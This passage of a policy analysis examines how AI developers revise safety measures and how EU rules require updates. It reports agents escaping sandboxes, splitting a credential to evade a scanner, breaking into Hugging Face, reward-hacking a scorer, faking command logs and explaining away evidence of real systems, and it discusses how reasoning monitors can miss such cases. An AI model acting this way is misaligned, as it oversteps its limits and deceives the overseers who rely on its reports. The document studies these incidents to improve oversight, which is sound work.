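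A developer can also redefine its thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research. Such changes may have good scientific reasons, but they make it harder to compare judgments made at different times.

The people who make these judgments can also change. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

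Some critics accept a developer's conclusion but distrust how the developer reached it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 but argued that its decision process was breaking down. He later reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method of an Anthropic Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. A weak method can lead to the right conclusion while models are well below the danger level, and fail once they get close to it.

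Developers do not always decide in their own favour. OpenAI gave Astra its most burdensome rating and delayed parts of its development and release. But OpenAI itself also decided, on the same day, that its safeguards were good enough for release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed taking some of these decisions away from developers. His November 2026 plan, described in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, would require testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. Regulators could block a release, or even internal training, if they found the risk unacceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces an earlier objection from Nathan Calvin that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a model. The effect of Amodei's proposal depends on how much evidence regulators would need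 to find a risk unacceptable.

### Reading an uncertain or missing result

Developers have not always treated uncertainty in the same way:

| Decision | Evidence at the time | How the developer treated the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology, May 2025 | Tests could not exclude the danger | As crossed |
| ChatGPT agent, biology, July 2025 | No definitive evidence of the danger | As crossed |
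| Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons, June 2026 | A less clear case than earlier models | As not crossed |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyberattacks, 7 August 2026 | Early tests could not exclude the danger | As possibly crossed, with stricter controls |

Mythos 5 stands out because Anthropic had serious doubts and still judged the threshold not crossed. This is partly explained by a change in Anthropic's policy, which since February 2026 has put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. The judgment also made less practical difference than the labels suggest because, as gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* points out, Anthropic introduced protective measures against both known and novel weapons anyway.

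The same article argues that gaps in measurement make developers more likely to conclude "not crossed". Testing whether a model can help create a novel weapon is especially hard because nobody can safely build one to find out. In the invented example above, a developer that never runs its test still faces a 20% chance of danger, and if it is reassured by the lack of a bad result, it is treating that chance as zero.

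Treating every gap in the evidence as a danger doesn't work either, because no set of tests is ever complete. Every new model would trigger the strictest measures, and the thresholds would no longer help developers decide which models need them. The article suggests adding intermediate warning levels, so that developers have to act on partial evidence without first declaring the full threshold crossed. OpenAI took much the same approach to Astra in its 7 August announcement, introducing stricter controls immediately and leaving the final rating until further tests were done.

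## How do developers revise safety measures when their understanding changes?

A developer may revise a safety measure because new research or an incident provides new evidence about the risk. It may also do so because of a rival's conduct or the measure's cost, which mostly change what the developer gains or loses by being careful. In the invented case, the developer could replace its medical filter after reading the May paper, or only after a user was hospitalized. It could also drop the filter because a rival had dropped its own, or reject the better one because it costs twice as much to run.

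In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers' policies, METR expected updates to come from a deeper understanding of the risks and from better evaluations. But an outsider who sees only the new measure can't tell whether these were the reasons for it. Anthropic had a good reason to loosen its biology filters, which were blocking too many harmless questions. A company can also tighten a filter mainly to reassure the public.

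Sometimes it is unclear even whether a change strengthens or weakens safety measures. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and said it would handle that risk through its rules for model behaviour and its limits on political campaigning. Anyone who read only the framework would think OpenAI had stopped managing the risk. It helps to look at what a developer did before and after a change, and at what triggered it.

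### What OpenAI had learned before the break-in

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two failures that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

In the first, staff told the model to post the results of a programming exercise only to the company's internal chat, but the exercise's instructions asked for them on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point.

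In the other, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and later rejoined them. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

Many safety measures for AI assistants check one action at a time, so they can miss harm that builds over several steps, as the invented medical filter did. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. It then trained the model to retain instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work.

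OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations. The new measures caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop in its part of the system. The command did no harm because it timed out, but no safety measure had stopped it. OpenAI restored limited access and kept adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

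In this case, the understanding of risk had changed, at least inside OpenAI. Staff had seen a new kind of failure, changed the safety measures to address it and tested the result. OpenAI also concluded that developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of evaluations, but it had not applied that lesson everywhere. It published this account on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected its own agents to a break-in at another company.

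### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which could use software tools and take many actions without a person approving each one. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but it reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they got around the controls, communicated with one another and broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

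Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

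Many of the agents were given tasks they could not solve. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. Their reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained this way, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

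The underlying problem was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. This had been known for at least a decade, but the agents went further than in earlier cases, and more of them cooperated.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. One agent left a message for other agents on 12 May, and another agent reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents caused an outage. OpenAI's security team closed the weakness it knew about, rebuilt the affected system and let the evaluations resume. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand how important the agents' communication was. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act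 on several warnings.

This makes it hard to say when OpenAI's understanding changed. Under a continuing standard, one side could argue that it changed in late May, when one team saw the behaviour, while OpenAI could argue that it changed on 20 July, when its investigators connected the events. The evidence existed inside the company for about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people deciding whether to resume the evaluations didn't have all of it.

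OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safety measures to measure the models' full abilities. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise the surrounding systems. That rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI also found that its current monitor of written reasoning, which had not been running on the original evaluations, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

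The finding about the monitor is weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI improved the monitor during its investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. If the current monitor includes those improvements, OpenAI was partly testing it on the same events it had used to improve it. The version available in early July might have done worse.

### Training pauses and new requirements

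Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, an automatic score rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so reward hacking can easily develop. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

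Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored staff use of frontier models and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a most-severe alert is false. OpenAI also began writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In training, it is expanding the use of scoring that rewards models for recognising an impossible task and stopping safely.

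The incident was one of two reasons for these changes. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. The other reason was that Astra might be rated Critical, a level at which OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pausing a model's development.

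The dates separate some of these causes. The first pause came straight after the break-in, and OpenAI extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use after its 7 August finding. The two-week pause may have been a response to either event, or an attempt to show the public that OpenAI was acting. Outsiders could have judged the reason if OpenAI had published a dated decision stating the evidence and the conditions for restarting.

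### Anthropic finds the same gap

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. An outside company had built the test environments and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also built a filter that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

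Anthropic also asked outside testers to adopt new practices: closing internet access by default, checking that every task is solvable, monitoring the model as it works, and phrasing limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is safer than "you do not have internet access", because a model told it has no access may conclude that any connection it finds is simulated.

Some of Anthropic's revisions came months before the public incidents, and the company traced them to problems it had found in training:

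| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic found | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards, for instance by piling caveats onto answers to look honest | Discarded three days of training and altered the tasks involved |
| April | Flawed training tasks were appearing faster than staff could vet them | Froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for repair |
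| April | Security risks were growing faster than its defences | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work |

These changes came before the July disclosures, so bad publicity is unlikely to explain them. But Anthropic acknowledges that they did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. OpenAI had left much the same gap. Both companies had strengthened monitoring for other work while giving models hacking tasks with fewer safety measures than customers would get.

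Anthropic later tested whether flawed training tasks could have contributed to the incidents. It trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The result supports the repairs Anthropic had begun in April, before it had this evidence. It does not show that flawed tasks were the only cause, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they were.

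In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its later account of paused training is compatible with this, because it stopped the riskier tasks but not all work on those models. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes this pause as similar to OpenAI's but probably smaller. It also argues that blocking an escape isn't enough, because every attempt is a failure that someone needs to investigate. Anthropic's new filter does alert a person, so its value depends partly on how that person responds.

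### A corrected explanation

Anthropic also changed its explanation of why its incidents happened. In July it had called them closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the real internet was a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence that they believed it. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' written reasoning.

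Anthropic reached its new view partly by experiment. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

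Closing the open connection would be enough if it was the whole problem, but if the model tends to explain away signs of danger, it may do so again wherever containment fails, and the developer also has to change its training. Anthropic added evaluations for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution. In Anthropic's simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but models may behave differently on real systems.

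The assessment also corrected the number of incidents, because Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a case from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and no others of similar severity. Anthropic regarded the behaviour as a serious form of a known problem. It had learned more about the possible consequences than about the problem itself.

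### A second escape and a stricter rule

In September, within weeks of OpenAI's August report, one of the company's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October.

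During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors, got out of their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before restarting. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company found no way for agents to both reach the internet easily and hide their actions from its monitors. This finding does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, or routes whose use agents could not hide from the monitors.

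OpenAI had made its rule on internet access much stricter by November. In July, agents without direct internet access could still install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. In its November account, OpenAI says that frontier training should have no live internet access, given the current state of research on model behaviour, monitoring and internet security. It also has its strongest models continuously look for ways out. Here the safety measure tracked the evidence quite closely. OpenAI learned from each escape that it had relied too much on a barrier, and it then removed a connection or added another layer.

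An outside report by METR and Redwood on 22 October was less reassuring. Their pilot review, carried out earlier in the year, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

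### Monitoring when written reasoning is less reliable

Many of the new measures depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. This is useful when the reasoning includes an explicit plan to cheat. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

Monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as its models grow more capable. When Anthropic ran new monitors over its old incidents, it found that one that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. The same monitor caught the other cases, and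 Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Developers can make the problem worse by rewarding a model in training for reasoning that looks good, because the model may learn to leave out its actual reasons. In spring 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their chains of thought, and it added technical barriers to make a repeat less likely. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 recommend that automatic graders not see a model's reasoning at all, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports.

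A record of the model's actions can mislead too. During the Hugging Face incident, agents developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small tests. Investigators could reconstruct what had happened partly because the agents tried to fool the automatic scorer but made little effort to alter their written reasoning, and future investigators can't count on agents leaving that reasoning intact.

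OpenAI has responded by combining different kinds of evidence. In its new monitoring, detectors first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The September guidelines also recommend storing transcripts where nobody can alter them and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. During training, OpenAI relies more on containment and monitoring because it is less sure how the model will behave.

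This revision changes the type of safety measures more than their strictness. The developer still reads the model's reasoning but relies less on it being complete. The reason is largely scientific, since Anthropic's test exposed a weakness that having more staff read the same reasoning would not necessarily fix. To show that readability is declining, a developer could run the same monitorability test on each successive model and publish the results. If the test changed between models, outsiders could mistake the effect of a harder test for a decline in readability.

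### Making the case before training

Developers have usually assessed models after building them. OpenAI now wants more of that assessment done earlier, using safety cases like the one Google DeepMind's framework requires before broad release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where failures can kill people.

OpenAI's September guidelines cover reinforcement learning and call safety cases "an aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that its safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. By 18 November it reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

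On 30 November OpenAI proposed a similar principle for the whole industry. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond agreed capability levels. The first level would focus on whether developers could reliably monitor the model.

A safety case could make revisions easier to follow because it links each claim to its evidence. Suppose OpenAI had written one for its July evaluations, based on the claim that agents could not communicate or reach the internet. The late-May observations would have contradicted that claim, and anyone responsible for the case would have had to explain why the evaluations could continue. This only works if the people who see the contrary evidence know that the case depends on the claim it contradicts.

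A further weakness of a case written before a large training run is that the developer has to predict the finished model's abilities from smaller models or earlier versions. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a limit defined by perplexity alone, which is presumably why OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations.

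OpenAI's evidence that monitoring was getting harder helped motivate the proposal, as did competition. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a disadvantage to rivals, and argued that common standards would let developers be careful without falling behind.

### Dropping a promise because rivals might continue

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the policy's reason, which was that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong safety measures "could result in a world that is less safe".

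The argument has some force, because a pause by the most careful developer does not reduce the risk from other developers' models and could leave less careful companies in the lead. But it is a claim about competitors, and it gives no new reason to think that a model beyond Anthropic's control would be less dangerous than the earlier policy assumed. Judging by this stated reason, Anthropic's view of the incentives changed more than the scientific understanding of the hazard did.

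This argument faces two serious objections. Every developer can make it about the others, so if they all accept it, nobody pauses. It also assumes that one developer's restraint has little influence on its rivals, which may be false if a pause makes it easier for them to pause too or puts pressure on them to do so.

Later events partly support each side. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic stopped some of its own training. According to InfoCom's report, it also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any safety incidents. Unilateral pauses were therefore possible, but they were short, and many covered only part of a company's work. They provide little evidence about whether a developer could sustain a year-long pause.

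Anthropic could still pause after dropping its commitment, and it did so more than once in August. But it had given up a standard that outsiders could hold it to. Under the earlier policy, they could have asked whether a condition stated in advance had been met and whether Anthropic had kept its word. They can assess a voluntary pause only after the company chooses it, and they may never learn of one it rejected. To address the competitive problem, Anthropic also called in August for the creation, as soon as possible, of a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to control its pace.

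A framework could go further and let a developer weaken a measure whenever competitors lack one. In the invented case, suppose a competitor releases an equally capable chatbot with no medical filter. Someone who wants to poison another person can now use that chatbot, so the developer's filter prevents less harm than before, and weakening it might add little to the total risk. But a user who asks the developer's chatbot an innocent question about her medicines still relies on its filter for protection, whatever competitors do.

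The same distinction applies to agents that escape. Hugging Face would have suffered just as much if every other developer had contained its agents equally badly. A clause about rivals is therefore easiest to defend for deliberate misuse, and only when the rival's model offers the same dangerous help. A developer that relies on such a clause should publish its evidence about the rival's model, estimate the added risk, and say when it would restore the stronger measure, so that a rival's temporary lapse does not become a permanent reason for weaker protection.

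### What outsiders can check

OpenAI has published a fairly detailed record of the July incident. OpenAI (2026) first announced its involvement on 21 July and later added dated updates to the same page. The August timeline shows when agents first communicated, when they reached the internet and when security staff responded. These dates show outsiders that OpenAI had relevant evidence before it changed its measures.

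The independent investigation tested only part of that account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They did not assess how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate, according to Greenblatt's own summary (2026) of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their findings are good evidence about what the agents did, but don't confirm that OpenAI chose the right response.

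A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.

Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's review of incidents at Anthropic. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms should make it easier to find out whether Anthropic had earlier warnings of its own.

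Neither arrangement covers ordinary decisions that never become public incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth. Investigators would ask what drove the behaviour and how training or deployment produced it. Ideally, independent researchers would lead the work or at least review it.

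An incident log would explain why a developer tightened a sandbox better than why it dropped a promise. To understand Anthropic's February policy change, outsiders would need to know what the company had learned about its rivals since making the original commitment, and whether it had considered narrowing the commitment instead. To evaluate a loosened filter, they would need results from the same test before and after the change, including which harmful requests the filter still blocked and which harmless ones it now allowed. If the developer changed the filter and the test together, outsiders could not tell whether users were better protected, even with a complete set of scores.

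## Which AI rules require developers to update their safety measures?

Rules may also require a developer to revise a safety measure. The most detailed rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but it sets out one way to meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to reassess a model when new evidence undermines their case for its safety. California requires much less, mainly a yearly review of the developer's safety framework, and New York will require the same from January 2027.

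The EU chapter covers only systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must always assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Bad advice to one user about her medicines probably falls outside the chapter, so the Code would probably not have required the developer in the invented case to replace its medical filter. The Code would apply if the developer used the same kind of filter to block help with biological weapons and the May paper reported the same weakness there.

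### How the Code defines an up-to-date measure

The glossary of the European Commission's chapter defines a measure as "appropriate" if it is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or a more innovative approach. Best practice means the methods "accepted amongst providers" as the best "at any given point in time". The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

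Best practice changes when developers accept a new method, while the state of the art can change when researchers publish one. The filter that reads whole conversations might therefore be state of the art in May 2027 but not become best practice until most developers have adopted it. The definition of state of the art leaves open whether a single prototype is enough to shift the "forefront".

One of the Code's recitals, which explain how to read its commitments, says that developers will "often" have to match or exceed the state of the art for their measures to count as appropriate. The exception is when a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This exception is hard to meet. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons, so it could hardly have used the exception to justify an older filter. The word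 "often" still leaves room to argue that a particular measure need not be state of the art.

The Code is stricter about tests than about safety measures. Evaluations and the methods for modelling and estimating risk must be "at least state-of-the-art", while safety measures must be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against attempts to get around them. A developer must therefore replace an outdated test, but can argue for keeping an outdated filter if the remaining risk is still acceptable. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must replace the filter too.

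### One new paper under the Code

The developer first has to find the May paper. Measure 3.1 requires it to gather information that isn't tied to one model, using methods such as literature reviews, web searches and expert interviews. This is part of a full risk assessment, so the measure does not clearly require anyone to read new papers every week. Measure 3.5 partly fills this gap by requiring developers to monitor a model after release, which they can do by following public forums, paying people who report flaws, or supporting outside research.

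Developers must also give independent evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safety measures, unless a model qualifies as similar to one already considered safe. A developer normally cannot delay an evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. If the university researchers had worked under these terms, the developer could have known about the weakness weeks before the paper was published.

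The developer then decides whether the paper matters enough to require an update to its Model Report. Before release, it had to send this report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to justify its view that the risks were acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined that justification. The Code's examples include developments that weaken the external validity of earlier evaluations or substantially improve evaluation methods.

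One of the May paper's three findings, that single-message tests reveal little about conversations, fits the examples almost exactly. Another, that people can extract dangerous advice in pieces, counts if it makes the earlier risk assessment materially inaccurate, which seems likely for biological weapons. The third, that a better filter exists, is not among the examples, although the list is not exhaustive. A better remedy is a weak ground for complaint on its own, as it is under the EU's product liability directive.

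The developer may also have set its own trigger for an update. Its Model Report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If it wrote in January that the case for release would fail if the filter didn't work in long conversations, the May paper would meet that condition, and the developer would find it hard to call the result irrelevant.

Once the justification is in doubt, the developer must repeat the full risk assessment, though it can reuse any parts that are still sound. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safety measures, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If the paper appeared at the start of May and the developer took two weeks to decide that it applied, four weeks of testing would end in mid-June. The developer would send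 the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

That timetable is only an illustration, because the Code requires the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after the developer becomes aware of the problem. By contrast, the court in the American asbestos case *Borel* held manufacturers to what an expert would have known. Under the Code, a developer that never saw the paper could argue that the period for updating its report had not begun. The AI Office could answer that the developer had failed to monitor its model properly, but that would be a different breach and might be harder to prove.

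The paper could also affect the developer's safety framework, which covers all its models. Measure 1.3 requires a reassessment when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe the framework has been materially undermined, for example because safety measures have become much less effective. Serious incidents and near misses count too, including those involving another company's similar model, so the break-in at Hugging Face could have required other developers, as well as OpenAI, to reassess their frameworks. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Such a record would have helped outsiders understand many of the 2026 revisions, although the full version goes only to the AI Office.

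### Scheduled reviews

A developer must reassess its framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, even if nothing prompts it to do so earlier. It must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report every six months for its most capable models.

A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, even if scientific understanding has changed a great deal. If the January model stayed the same, the developer would owe no scheduled report in July, and the May paper would lead to an update only if the developer, or later the AI Office, thought it gave reasonable grounds for one.

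When a developer changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, for instance by giving it new tools, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing the change. When new research prompts the assessment, people are already using the model, so the assessment has to happen after release. The Code does not say whether the developer must restrict the model during that assessment.

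### Older models as a reference point

Developers can compare a new model with an older one instead of repeating every check. Under Appendix 2 of the Code, an older model can serve as a "safe reference model" if it came out before the chapter was published in July 2025, or has since passed the full assessment and the AI Office has its report. The developer must also know enough about the older model to make the comparison, and have no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

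A new model counts as similarly safe for a given systemic risk if it brings no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher on relevant tests apart from minor differences, and has no known change that would materially increase the risk. The developer then doesn't need outside evaluations for that risk. It can skip the six-monthly reports only if the model is similarly safe for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

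This part of the Code resembles a time-of-adoption standard. A model released in June 2025 can qualify as a reference model without having gone through the full assessment. But it can lose that status because of new evidence. If the May paper showed that the older model's filter was inadequate, the developer would have six months, until November, to find another reference model or complete the checks it had skipped for the newer one.

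During the six months, the developer would still have to update the newer model's report if the paper meant that the justification in it no longer held. The grace period covers only the checks that the comparison had allowed the developer to skip. Even so, people could keep using a model for half a year without outside evaluation after the reason for skipping that evaluation had disappeared.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers also have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply with the AI Act itself.

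### A voluntary code and binding duties

The duties behind the Code apply whether or not a developer signs it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four duties in Article 55 of the AI Act: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act gives little detail about how to meet them, so the Commission had independent experts draft the Code.

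CSET wrote in 2025 that following the Code would bring a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume compliance with the Act. The European Commission makes a more modest claim in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), calling the Code an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance and saying that signing it offers more legal certainty than other methods. Whether a developer owes compensation would be a separate question for a court.

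Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign. A company outside the Code still has to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it has not committed to a review every 12 months or a report every six. It would have to persuade the AI Office that its own method was good enough, and the Office might use the Code as a guide to how thorough that method should be.

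The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Inadequate safeguards can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled.

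### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

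On 6 November the Commission sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

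Some of these questions were about how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response to the incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so its questions covered new scientific evidence as well as past harm.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not until January. The Commission said publicly only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Any case could depend on how far the Act applies to a developer's own testing. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during internal or contracted tests, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could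 still count as a failure of risk assessment.

### Updating the Code itself

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected it to become outdated. When the Commission published it, the experts asked for regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. Between reviews, they wanted the AI Office to issue guidance on new developments.

The Commission has so far relied on guidance and left the July 2025 text in place. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk, with priorities and a checklist. The Code requires that the people responsible for managing risk have access to the information they need. The people who let OpenAI's evaluations resume in July did not have the information they needed.

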